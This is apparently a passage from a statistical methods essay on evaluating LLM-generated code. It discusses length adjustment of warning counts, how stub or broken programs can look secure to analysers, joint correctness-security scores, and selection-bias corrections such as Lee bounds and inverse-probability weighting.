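With an offset, the regression compares warning densities and assumes, as dividing by lines does, that warnings grow in proportion to lines. An offset is appropriate when the count is a share of some total. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), for example, uses one to model how many of a project's rules for AI agents are prohibitions. Every prohibition is one of the rules, so a project with twice as many rules has twice as many chances to include one. Warnings have no such fixed relation to lines. If the true elasticity is 0.6, an offset still fixes it at 1, and the difference of 0.4 biases *β* and makes the prompt that produces longer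 code look better than it is.

Estimating *γ* requires programs of varied length under each prompt. If every program had 40 lines under the plain prompt and 60 under the new one, a regression could not separate the prompt's effect on warnings from that of the extra 20 lines. The model above also assumes that the prompt has the same proportional effect at every length. Adding a *T* × log *L* term relaxes this assumption, and the o3 and Qwen3 figures suggest that comparisons between models will often need it.

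The uncertainty of the estimates depends on how the counts vary. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson model, assumes that the variance equals the mean. Warnings usually vary more than that because they cluster within programs. *The Influence of Code Smells in Efferent Neighbors on Class Stability* (2026) reports this kind of excess variation, called overdispersion, in its counts and uses a negative binomial model for that reason. In that model,

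$$\text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}$$

where *μ* is the mean and a smaller *k* means more clustering. With a mean of 10 warnings and a *k* of 2, the variance is 60 instead of 10. A Poisson model would then give standard errors about 2.4 times too small, and chance differences between prompts would often look significant. Programs for the same task also resemble each other, so the analysis needs a term for each task as well.

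### Three answers from one experiment

Suppose a new prompt makes every program 50 per cent longer, the length elasticity *γ* is 0.6, and the prompt's effect at fixed length, *β*, is −0.1. The extra length multiplies the expected number of warnings by 1.5 to the power 0.6, or about 1.28. The effect at fixed length multiplies it by *e* to the power −0.1, or about 0.90. Together, they multiply the expected number of warnings by about 1.15.

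If the plain prompt produces programs of 40 lines with 10 warnings, the results are as follows.

| | Plain prompt | New prompt | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source lines | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Warnings per program | 10 | 11.5 | +15% |
| Warnings per 100 lines | 25 | 19.2 | −23% |
| Expected warnings in a 60-line program | 12.8 | 11.5 | −10% |

The 15 per cent rise in warnings per program would suggest that the prompt made the code worse, while the 23 per cent fall in warnings per line would suggest an improvement. Both calculations are correct. The rise is the total effect of the prompt, and it is what a reviewer would face. At fixed length, the prompt reduced warnings by 10 per cent. The fall in warnings per line is larger, but more than half of it comes from dividing by lines when warnings grow more slowly than lines do.

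### How adjustment can bias a randomised experiment

*β* and *γ* were known in the example, but researchers have to estimate them in a real experiment. Randomly assigning prompts makes the two groups of programs comparable as a whole, but programs of equal length under the two prompts may still differ in other ways, so the estimate of *β* may be wrong.

Suppose a model can solve a task with a simple algorithm or an elaborate one, and it uses each half the time under both the old prompt and the new one. The elaborate algorithm takes more lines and produces more warnings. The new prompt's only effect is to add 20 lines of input checks, which produce no warnings.

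| | Simple algorithm | Elaborate algorithm | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 20 lines, 2 warnings | 40 lines, 6 warnings | 30 lines, 4 warnings |
| New prompt | 40 lines, 2 warnings | 60 lines, 6 warnings | 50 lines, 4 warnings |

The average number of warnings is 4 under both prompts, so comparing the averages correctly shows no effect. Among programs of 40 lines, however, the one from the plain prompt has 6 warnings and the one from the new prompt has 2. The first is an elaborate algorithm and the second is a simple one with input checks added, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the new prompt removes two-thirds of the warnings. Including length in a regression produces the same error.

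The bias arises because the choice of algorithm affects both length and warnings, and nobody recorded which algorithm each program used. When more elaborate algorithms produce both more lines and more warnings, adjusting for length makes whichever prompt or model writes longer code look better than it is. Keeping only programs that pass their tests can cause a similar problem, since passing also depends on unmeasured factors.

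Dubois and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The remaining answers of about the baseline's length were all good, and nearly all the bad ones were short. The regression therefore attributed the losses to shortness, and the estimated win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Penalising large length coefficients lowered it to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

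### Pairing tasks and matching lengths

Most prompt experiments already pair their programs by task, which gives a more precise estimate of the total effect. Pairing also allows an estimate at fixed length from changes within tasks:

$$\log \frac{W_1}{W_0} = \beta + \gamma \log \frac{L_1}{L_0}$$

The subscripts 1 and 0 mark the new and plain prompts. Pairing answers to the same task is a better way to estimate *γ* than comparing easy tasks with hard ones, which need different kinds of code. The ratio is undefined when either program has no warnings, so a count model with a term for each task is more practical. Pairing doesn't control for the choice of algorithm, which can vary between two answers to the same task.

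Several answers per task under each prompt would help to estimate *γ*, but would require more generation and testing. The archive that Huang and colleagues used already holds nine more answers for each model and problem. Comparing them could show how warnings change with length for the same task and model.

Matching compares only programs of similar length, for example pairs within 10 per cent of each other. It does not require a formula for how warnings grow with length, but it discards every program without a match. If one prompt nearly always produces longer code, the few remaining matches pair its unusually short programs with the other prompt's unusually long ones, which is how the 40-line comparison above went wrong. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, a score that averaged results separately for longer and shorter answers was by far the easiest to inflate by truncating answers. Truncation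 added 40.8 points to it, compared with 8.5 for the regression-based score.

If code lengths don't overlap between prompts, matching fails visibly because it finds no pairs of similar length. A regression still produces an estimate, but only by extrapolating. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) criticises AlpacaEval's length adjustment for not checking for overlap. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data can't show how good its shorter answers would be. A simple plot of the lengths under each prompt shows whether they overlap before any adjustment is run.

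Sometimes the extra length is itself the improvement, so controlling for length can hide it. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), language models wrote short descriptions of patients. Controlling for word count left more than 90 per cent of the effect on how well the descriptions conveyed patients' appraisals and coping strategies. But the effect on how well they conveyed a sense of threat collapsed when the researchers matched descriptions by length, because the additional words described the threat. Code has the same problem when a prompt asks for input validation. A program with validation and one without it can be equally long only if they also differ elsewhere, so matching them by length no longer tests the change that the prompt was meant to produce.

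### Setting length limits in the prompt

An experimenter can also try to control length directly. One design randomly assigns either the plain or the new prompt, along with a limit of either 30 or 60 lines, so that each of the four combinations produces a quarter of the programs. Comparing prompts under the same limit avoids selecting programs by the length they turned out to have. This design needs twice as many programs as an experiment without limits.

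Models may not keep to the limit, so the study has to report how often they do. *Ruler* (2024), a study of length control in ordinary text, counts an answer as a precise match if its length falls within a narrow range around the target and as a flexible match if it falls within a wider one. The same scoring would work for source lines. Programs that miss the target should stay in the analysis under their assigned limit, because dropping them would bring back the selection the design was meant to avoid. If the new prompt still produces longer programs than the plain one under the same limit, the comparison only partly controls for length.

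A length limit also changes the task. A model that has to fit its answer into 30 lines might drop error handling, choose a different algorithm or squeeze several statements onto one line, and each of these can change the warnings. The result applies to prompts with a length limit, which people may not use in practice.

### Sensitivity analysis

None of these designs measures the hidden choice of algorithm. Researchers can instead use sensitivity analysis to estimate how much their conclusion depends on what they don't know. It needs no new programs, but it gives a range of answers without showing which is correct.

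The simplest version varies the elasticity, *γ*. In the worked example, the number of warnings rose by 15 per cent while length rose by 50 per cent. The earlier LiveCodeBench estimates of average elasticity range from 0.39 for o3 to 0.98 for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B. An elasticity of 0.39 would imply that warnings fell by only 1.5 per cent at fixed length, while 0.98 would imply a fall of 22 per cent. Below about 0.35, the prompt would appear to increase warnings at fixed length. The claim that this prompt makes the model more careful therefore needs a good estimate of *γ* for that model and analyser.

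A researcher can also work out how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. Suppose an elaborate algorithm doubles the expected number of warnings in a program of a given length. If half of the plain-prompt programs at that length used it, compared with 36 per cent of the new-prompt programs, that alone would produce the 10 per cent fall. Reading a sample of equal-length programs and recording which algorithm each uses would show whether the gap is that large.

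## Why broken code can look clean when every output is scored

A static analyser can report faults only in code that exists, so a program that leaves out the difficult part of a task gets no findings for that part. In a study that scores every output, such a program can look like good code even if the study adjusts for length.

### What an unfinished program leaves out

Suppose a model answers the exam-score task with a stub.

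```python
def count_passes(scores):
    raise NotImplementedError
```

This function fails every test, yet its cyclomatic complexity is 1, lower than that of either working solution. Pylint gives it the same 2 documentation warnings as the short solution and one fewer than the long one. Warning density doesn't separate the stub from the short solution either, because both have 100 warnings per 100 source lines. A file with a syntax error gets only one message, because Pylint reports the error and skips its other checks.

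Broken code has a larger advantage when outputs are scored on security findings. An empty function has no risky operations, so it can't contain a vulnerability. A program that solves an unrelated, harmless task also gets a perfect score. Dividing the number of findings by lines of code makes no difference, because zero findings remain zero.

The problem is most serious for methods designed to reduce security findings, because deleting a risky operation removes the finding just as well as fixing it does. Researchers could easily miss this, since they often measured security and correctness on different sets of tasks. They did so because most collections of security tasks had no functional tests, and the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP are too simple to produce many vulnerabilities.

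### Four methods for securing generated code

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, measured both properties on the same programs. They tested four methods:

- SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on secure and vulnerable code.
- CodeGuard+ adds security hints to the prompt and steers the model towards secure code as it writes.
- PromSec scans the code with a tool such as Bandit, then revises the prompt and tries again until the tool finds nothing.

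In one example, the task was to create files that each contain a random number. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a program that passed all the tests but let an attacker write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, the same model produced only the import statements and the function header, and an analyser finds nothing wrong with those.

The main experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, which come with tests, and 1,201 from SecCodePLT. The SecCodePLT tasks had no tests, so Dai and colleagues created SecCodePLT+ by having a language model write test inputs and running the reference solutions to get the expected outputs. To count toward the joint score, a program had to pass all its tests and get no findings from CodeQL, Bearer or Bandit.

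The table shows what PromSec did to two OpenAI models on BigCodeBench.

| | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with PromSec | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No findings from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| No findings from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Pass rate | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Joint score | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |

With GPT-3.5, PromSec improved both analysers' results by about 9 points, but the pass rate fell by 19 points and the joint score by 8. CodeQL found nothing in about 99 per cent of the programs with or without PromSec, so its results had almost no room to improve.

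On the open models, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec also lowered the joint score on BigCodeBench. PromSec cut it by more than half for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised the score for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. CodeGuard+ also had an advantage, because its hints for each task came from the weaknesses that the analysers had found in the unmodified model's answer. These models are all small or old, chosen to match the ones in the methods' own papers, so the size of the drops may not carry over to newer models.

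SecCodePLT+ was too hard to show much about PromSec's effect. GPT-4o passed only 8.7 per cent of the tasks, and its joint score was 4.0 per cent without PromSec and 3.5 per cent with it. Some of the difficulty may come from the tests, which require the same output as the reference solution even where the task description allows a different one.

Dai and colleagues then read some of the programs that had become secure but stopped working. Their percentages imply that DeepSeek-Coder alone had written 146 working programs with a security finding on BigCodeBench. After PromSec, 63 of these had no findings but failed their tests. The vulnerable code was missing from 58 of them, and the other five were unrelated to the task. Across all four methods, 143 of 183 such programs had lost the vulnerable code. A few of SVEN's contained nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

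PromSec also broke about 70 per cent of the working programs in which the analysers had found no vulnerabilities, so deleting vulnerable code explains only part of the fall in correctness.

### From 98.5 per cent secure to 15.5 per cent

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) scored three of the same methods again on CodeSecEval, 180 Python tasks with tests for both function and security. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each program was secure. The percentages below are out of all the programs each method should have produced, so a missing program does not count as secure.

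| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passed the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Did not function | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Published joint score | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |

CodeQL classified 98.5 per cent of PromSec's programs as secure, but the published joint score was only 15.5 per cent, and even that is too high. A program had to satisfy both analysers and GPT-4o and pass the tests to count towards the joint score, so the score can't be higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. Yet the published score exceeds that share for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it nearly equals the share that GPT-4o judged secure, which suggests that the calculation left out the tests. If the test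 results are right, PromSec's joint score is at most 13.3 per cent.

Broken code accounts for most of the gap. CodeQL flagged only 1.5 per cent of PromSec's programs, so at least 58.5 per cent were non-functional but had no CodeQL findings. At least another 25 per cent ran and had no CodeQL findings but failed a test, in some cases perhaps because of a vulnerability that CodeQL had missed.

These results show that an analyser's verdict can be a poor guide to whether code is usable. They don't show how much harm the methods did, because Tessa and colleagues did not score the unmodified models in the same way. They also don't allow a fair ranking of the methods, since each ran on a different underlying model.

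### Four security scores

Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task. Of these, *v* compile, and *s* of those have no security findings. *c* programs pass the functional tests, and *b* pass the tests and also have no findings. Three common scores are then

$$\text{security rate} = \frac{s}{v} \qquad \text{secure-pass@1} = \frac{b}{n} \qquad \text{conditional security} = \frac{b}{c}$$

and a study averages each of them over its tasks. The security rate is 100 per cent minus the vulnerability rate, except that it leaves out programs that don't compile. Secure-pass@1 is the joint score. Conditional security is the share of passing programs that are secure, a form of correct-only scoring.

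Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, give the general form of the joint score, the probability that at least one of *k* programs drawn from the *n* is both correct and secure:

$$\text{secure-pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 programs are usable, secure-pass@1 is 20 per cent and secure-pass@5 is 78 per cent. The second figure matters only to someone who can tell which of the five programs to keep.

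Dai and colleagues thought that requiring a program to pass every test was too strict, since a developer can often finish a nearly complete program. Their own score, SAFE@k, gives partial credit:

$$\text{SAFE@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{secure}_i \cdot \frac{e^{\,p_i} - 1}{e - 1}$$

Here *secure* is 1 for a program with no findings and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of tests that the program passes. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.38 if it passes half and 0 if it passes none. This restores some of the credit for broken code. A version of `count_passes` that always returns 0 is correct for any list without a passing score, so it scores 0.13 if one test in five uses such a list.

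SAFE@1 and the joint score can move in opposite directions. With GPT-4o on SecCodePLT+, PromSec raised SAFE@1 from 10.7 to 12.3 per cent while the joint score fell. With GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench both fell, SAFE@1 by 14 per cent of its value and the joint score by 24 per cent. (The paper's text gives 28 per cent for SAFE@1, which does not match its table.)

An experiment in *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how the first three scores can disagree. It used CWEval, which has 119 tasks in five programming languages and tests each program for function and security. One method it compared, SecGuide, retrieves security guidelines and adds them to the prompt. The counts below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and are calculated from the published percentages.

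| | Plain prompt | With SecGuide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that compiled | 110 | 80 |
| Compiled and secure | 54 | 56 |
| Passed the functional tests | 88 | 37 |
| Passed and secure | 51 | 35 |
| Security rate | 49% | 70% |
| Conditional security | 58% | 95% |
| Joint score | 43% | 29% |

The security rate rose by 21 points although SecGuide produced only two more secure programs. Nearly all of the increase came from a smaller denominator, because the rate counts only programs that compile and 30 fewer did. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the security rate rose by 10 points even though the number of secure programs fell from 45 to 24.

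Conditional security rose even more, from 58 to 95 per cent. SecGuide may have made the working programs safer, but selection bias could explain some of the rise, because only 37 programs passed instead of 88.

Conditional security is also undefined for a task that the model never solves, where *c* is zero. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) counts such a task as zero. A model that solves half the tasks, always securely, then scores 50 per cent instead of 100, so the score still partly measures coding ability. Wang and colleagues' formula has the same rule, but their published values equal the average joint score divided by the average pass rate. That calculation gives an unsolved task no weight, so two studies can report different quantities as "security among correct programs".

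### Running attacks instead of scanning the code

A joint score that relies on an analyser to check security can count many vulnerable programs as usable, because the analyser can miss their vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues inspected 44 programs by hand and found real vulnerabilities in 21. CodeQL had detected 2 of them, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9.

Newer studies increasingly run security tests. For a function that reads files from one folder, a security test might request a file outside the folder and check that the function refuses. *DualGauge* (2025) runs functional and security tests on the same program. It points out that comparing a program's output with an expected answer is often not enough for a security test, because the program may do something unsafe while running without changing its output.

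Tests can be wrong too, and passing a set of security tests means only that those particular attacks failed. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) checked the tests for two of their three benchmarks by requiring them to accept a secure program and reject a version that worked but contained the vulnerability. They also kept some tests hidden from the models. Of the programs that passed every visible test, between 6 and 19 per cent failed a hidden one, depending on how much of the visible tests the models had seen.

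Stubs can still score well on security when the code is run, because a program that never opens a file can't open the wrong one. Liang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 11 tasks five times each, first with only the requirements in the prompt and then with the visible tests added.

| Result on the hidden tests | Requirements only | With visible tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure and working | 25 | 23 |
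| Secure but not working | 16 | 8 |
| Vulnerable | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 55 | 55 |

When the model was given the tests, its security rate fell from 75 to 56 per cent. This drop overstates how much the tests harmed security, because eight of the ten secure programs lost came from the group that did not work. The number of secure, working programs fell only from 25 to 23. More programs worked with the tests, and a working program has more opportunities to be vulnerable.

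### Usable output or care

A joint score measures how much usable code a model produces. A model can't raise it by leaving out the difficult part of a task, because a program that fails its tests scores zero. The score also covers every output, so a prompt can't improve it just by changing which programs count. A team choosing a tool to write code with little supervision needs roughly this measure.

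As a measure of how much care a model takes, the joint score is much weaker, because it is a product:

$$\text{joint score} = \text{pass rate} \times \text{share of passing programs that are secure}$$

A model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks and writes 80 per cent of those solutions securely gets a joint score of 48 per cent. So does a model that solves 80 per cent of the tasks and writes 60 per cent of those solutions securely. The joint score alone therefore can't distinguish a model that solves more tasks from one whose working solutions are more often secure.

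Wang and colleagues report nearly this situation for StarCoder2-3B, tested alone and with a security method called DeepGuard on 17 tasks.

| | StarCoder2-3B alone | With DeepGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 89.4% | 60.0% |
| Secure among passing programs | 68.5% | 99.2% |
| Joint score | 61.2% | 59.5% |

The joint score hardly changed, while the other two moved by about 30 points in opposite directions. The published rates can't show whether DeepGuard fixed vulnerable programs or broke them. If someone replaced every vulnerable working program in the unmodified model's output with an empty function, the pass rate and the joint score would both be 61.2 per cent, and all of the passing programs would be secure. That is almost exactly DeepGuard's result, but no vulnerability would have been repaired.

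The two parts of the joint score can also rank models differently. *BaxBench* has models write the server side of web applications, tests whether each application works and then attacks it. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best pass rate, at 62 per cent, and on average the attacks succeeded on about half of each model's correct programs. Yu and colleagues have since tested newer models on its 392 tasks. The last column below is calculated from their two rates.

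| Language model | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct programs that were exploitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 10.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 21.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.2% | 35.7% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.2% | 42.4% | 27% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 solved almost the same share of tasks, so the difference in their joint scores comes almost entirely from security. Claude Sonnet 5 has a higher joint score than GPT-5.1, but 27 per cent of its working programs were exploitable, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5.1's. That gap is small enough to be chance, and the two models did not solve the same tasks. Still, the joint scores give no sign that GPT-5.1's working programs may be more secure.

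A joint score can also improve mainly because the model solves more tasks. MACGEN, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, divides the work between agents that plan, advise on security, write and review. It raised GPT-5.1's joint score from 35.7 to 51.5 per cent, but the pass rate also rose, from 45.2 to 62.5 per cent. If the share of working programs that were secure had stayed at 79 per cent, the joint score would still have reached 49.4 per cent, so nearly 14 of the 16 points came from solving more tasks. Adding "this code will go into production" to a prompt could produce the same pattern if the sentence only made the model try harder to pass the tests.

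Extra care can even lower a joint score. Yu and colleagues point out that strict access checks may follow good security practice but fail tests written for a program without them.

The joint score is also hard to apply to ordinary warnings, because a researcher has to decide which ones disqualify a program. If any Pylint warning disqualifies it, both working exam-score solutions fail for lack of documentation, and the score no longer distinguishes good code from bad. A narrower rule, such as allowing no unused variables, avoids this problem but measures only one aspect of quality.

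*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses the joint score as its main result but also reports the pass rate and the security rate. When all three cover the same full set of outputs, a reader can work out how many programs were secure and working, secure but broken, vulnerable but working, or both vulnerable and broken. Publishing those four counts for each task would be better still, because it would show whether a method's secure programs came from tasks the unmodified model could already solve.

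## Selection bias when only passing solutions are scored

Scoring only passing solutions excludes stubs and other broken programs, but two models rarely pass exactly the same tasks. One may solve more of the hard tasks, whose solutions trigger more warnings. Even on a single task, a model's passing attempts may not be representative of all its attempts. Either effect can make one model's code look cleaner when both write equally clean code.

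### A change in the mix of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Models A and B write code of identical quality, with 4 warnings in every program for an easy task and 12 for a hard one. Both models pass 90 per cent of the easy tasks, but A passes 30 per cent of the hard ones and B passes 70 per cent.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks passed | 45 | 45 |
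| Hard tasks passed | 15 | 35 |
| Warnings in passing solutions | 360 | 600 |
| Average per passing solution | 6.0 | 7.5 |

B appears to write code with 25 per cent more warnings than A, although the two models would get the same count on any given task. The whole difference arises because solutions to hard tasks make up 44 per cent of B's passing solutions and 25 per cent of A's.

Dividing warnings by lines of code doesn't reliably fix this. If easy solutions have 10 lines and hard ones have 40, A's passing solutions have 34.3 warnings per 100 lines and B's have 32.4. B now looks slightly better than A instead of worse, but the difference still comes from the mix of easy and hard solutions that passed.

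A gap in pass rates does not cause this bias by itself. If A had passed 45 per cent of the easy tasks and 35 per cent of the hard ones, B would have passed twice as many of each, and both models would have averaged 7.5 warnings per passing solution. Equal pass rates don't guarantee a fair comparison either. A model that passed 70 per cent of the easy tasks and 50 per cent of the hard ones would solve 60 tasks, as many as A did, but its passing solutions would average 7.3 warnings instead of 6.0.

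### Selection among attempts at the same task

Comparing two models only on tasks that both solved can remove the difference in task mix, but it doesn't help if a model's passing programs differ from its other attempts at the same task.

Suppose a model can solve a task with a simple algorithm, which gets 2 warnings, or an elaborate one, which gets 6. Models C and D each make ten attempts, five with each algorithm. They write equally clean code, but C makes more mistakes with the elaborate one.

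| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple attempts that pass | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Elaborate attempts that pass | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average warnings, all attempts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average warnings, passing attempts | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Both models solved the task, so it counts as commonly solved. Yet D's passing programs have 43 per cent more warnings than C's, because the tests removed most of C's elaborate programs and few of D's. A study with one attempt per task has the same problem. Over 100 tasks like this one, both models would pass on about 40, and on those 40 C would still average about 2.8 warnings and D about 4.0.

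The bias can also make a model look worse. If input checks add warnings but help a program to pass, the tests mostly remove programs without such checks. A model that often omits these checks would then score worse on its passing code than on all its code.

### Tasks that pass under both models, one or neither

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare quality of life in a study where some patients die. If a treatment keeps very ill people alive, the treated survivors may be in worse health on average than the untreated survivors, even though the treatment harmed nobody.

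Frangakis and Rubin's answer was principal stratification, which *Informed decision‐making* describes as grouping people by the pair of outcomes they would have under the two treatments, although each person receives only one. People within a group are of the same kind, so any difference between treatments there is a causal effect. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, uses four groups: patients who would survive either way, only with the tube, only without it, or not at all. The survivor average causal effect is the average difference in outcome among patients who would survive either way.

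For code, passing the tests corresponds to survival. If B solves every task that A solves, the 100 tasks in the first example divide as follows.

| Group of tasks | Easy | Hard | Total | Average warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models pass | 45 | 15 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Only B passes | 0 | 20 | 20 | 12.0 |
| Only A passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neither passes | 5 | 15 | 20 | 10.0 |

On the 60 tasks that both models pass, each model's solutions average 6.0 warnings, so the survivor average effect is zero. B's overall average is 7.5 because it also includes 20 other solutions, which average 12.

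Code is easier to study than patients in two ways. A failed program still has a warning count, so researchers can also score every output, although scoring broken code has its own problems. They can also give both models the same task, whereas a patient usually gets only one treatment. However, they can't observe the same attempt under both models. A task that a model solves on only some attempts doesn't belong firmly to any of the four groups.

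*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes the more basic objection that the survivor effect applies to an unknown part of the population, which may be small or empty, so its role in decisions can be unclear. A team choosing a model for difficult work would learn little from a comparison limited to tasks that every candidate can do.

### Lee bounds

Researchers may still be able to put limits on the survivor effect when they can't tell which solutions pass under both conditions. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to do this to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Applicants entered the programme or a control group at random. Lee wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also affected who had a job.

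The method relies on monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment changes selection in only one direction. For models A and B, this means that any attempt that would pass under A would also pass under B. A's passing solutions then all belong to the group that passes under both, while B's also include some extra solutions. The share of extra solutions is

$$1 - \frac{\text{pass rate of A}}{\text{pass rate of B}} = 1 - \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 25\%$$

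The researcher doesn't know which 25 per cent of B's solutions are the extra ones, so the method tries both extremes:

- Removing the 20 solutions with the most warnings leaves 45 with 4 warnings and 15 with 12, an average of 6.0.
- Removing the 20 with the fewest leaves 25 with 4 warnings and 35 with 12, an average of about 8.7.

Subtracting A's average of 6.0 gives a difference between 0 and about 2.7 warnings. The true difference of zero equals the lower bound because all of B's extra solutions were for hard tasks, the extreme case which that bound represents. A researcher who saw only these bounds could not tell whether B's code was as clean as A's or much worse.

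Knowing the difficulty of each task can tighten the bounds. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes how to apply the method using characteristics known before treatment. On easy tasks, A and B have the same pass rate, so there is nothing to trim. On hard tasks, the method trims 20 of B's 35 solutions, but all 35 have 12 warnings each, so the average stays the same. Both bounds are therefore zero. In practice, solutions to similarly difficult tasks vary in their number of warnings, so the range would narrow but not shrink to a single value.

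The width of the bounds depends more on the gap between the two pass rates than on how many programs fail. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54 per cent of people, yet Lee estimated that the programme had raised wages by between 4.2 and 4.3 per cent. The range was this narrow because the two groups had nearly equal employment rates, which left almost nothing to trim. After four years, Lee could still rule out effects below −3.7 per cent or above 11.2 per cent. Worst-case bounds that did not rely on monotonicity ran from −75 to 80 per cent.

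If monotonicity fails, the bounds can exclude the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the treatment has no effect but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. A prompt that asks for input validation could easily violate monotonicity, because it might fix programs that crash on unusual input and break others by rejecting input that the tests expect them to accept.

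### Commonly solved tasks and repeated attempts

Restricting a comparison to tasks that every model solved is simple and needs no assumption about monotonicity, but it can leave very few tasks. *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how fast programs from 11 models ran, giving each model ten attempts at every task in HumanEval and MBPP. Only 70 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 242 of the 399 MBPP tasks were solved by all 11 models.

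Niu and colleagues also gave three models harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, with three attempts each. All three models solved the same 24 easy problems and 3 medium ones, but there was no problem among the 33 hard ones that all three solved, so the researchers could not compare the models on hard problems. For medium problems, they dropped GPT-3.5 and compared the other two models on the 12 problems that both solved.

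When a study compares models only on the tasks they all solved, adding a weak model changes the comparison between the strong ones. In one such study, the smallest model, Phi-2, solved 62.8 per cent of the HumanEval tasks, so the common set could not exceed 103 tasks. Comparing models in pairs keeps more tasks, but each pair then has its own set, and the results may not combine into a consistent ranking.

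More attempts can enlarge the common set. Suppose model A solves 15 of 50 hard tasks with one attempt at each. If it has a 30 per cent chance of solving any of them on each attempt, it would solve about 97 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts, and nearly all would enter the comparison. But if it always solves those 15 and never the other 35, extra attempts would add nothing. A single attempt per task can't distinguish these two cases.

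Repeated attempts do not remove selection within a task. Niu and colleagues used the first attempt that passed, which is no more typical of a model's code than any other passing attempt. However many attempts Model C made, its average would still be 2.8 warnings. Pooling all passing attempts can also bring back the task-mix problem, because a task with nine passes counts three times as much as one with three. Averaging within each task before averaging across tasks avoids this.

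With several attempts at each task, a researcher can also check how much selection there is. C's passing attempts average 2.8 warnings and its failing ones 5.2, while D's average 4.0 in both cases. A large gap like C's is a sign that passing solutions don't represent the rest. The gap can also arise because failed programs are unfinished, which a researcher would have to check by reading a sample of them.

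### Weighting by the chance of passing

Weighting keeps all the passing solutions but gives more weight to those that were less likely to pass. Each one gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of passing, *p*:

$$\text{weighted average} = \frac{\sum \text{warnings}_i / p_i}{\sum 1 / p_i}$$

In the first example, each of A's passing solutions to a hard task gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3, so the 15 solutions count as 50. B's 35 solutions each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.7 and also count as 50. Each model's 45 easy solutions count as 50. Both models' weighted averages are 8.0 warnings, the average for a benchmark that is half easy and half hard.

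This weighting works only if the passing solutions for each kind of task have similar warnings to the failing ones, and C's do not. C's overall chance of passing the task was 50 per cent, so all its passing solutions get the same weight and the average stays at 2.8. If the researcher had recorded each solution's algorithm, the weights would be 1 ÷ 0.8 for simple programs and 1 ÷ 0.2 for elaborate ones, bringing C's average to the correct value of 4.0.

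Weighting can't account for tasks that a model never solves, because there are no passing solutions to weight. It is also less reliable when successes are rare. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a task, one passing program counts as 50, so a single untidy answer could noticeably change the result.

The table shows the difference that each method would estimate in the two examples, where the true difference in quality is zero.

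| Method | B minus A | D minus C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all passing solutions | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Commonly solved tasks | 0 | 1.2 |
| Weighting by chance of passing each kind of task | 0 | 1.2 |
| Weighting by task and algorithm | 0 | 0 |
| Lee bounds | 0 to 2.7 | 0 to 2.4 |

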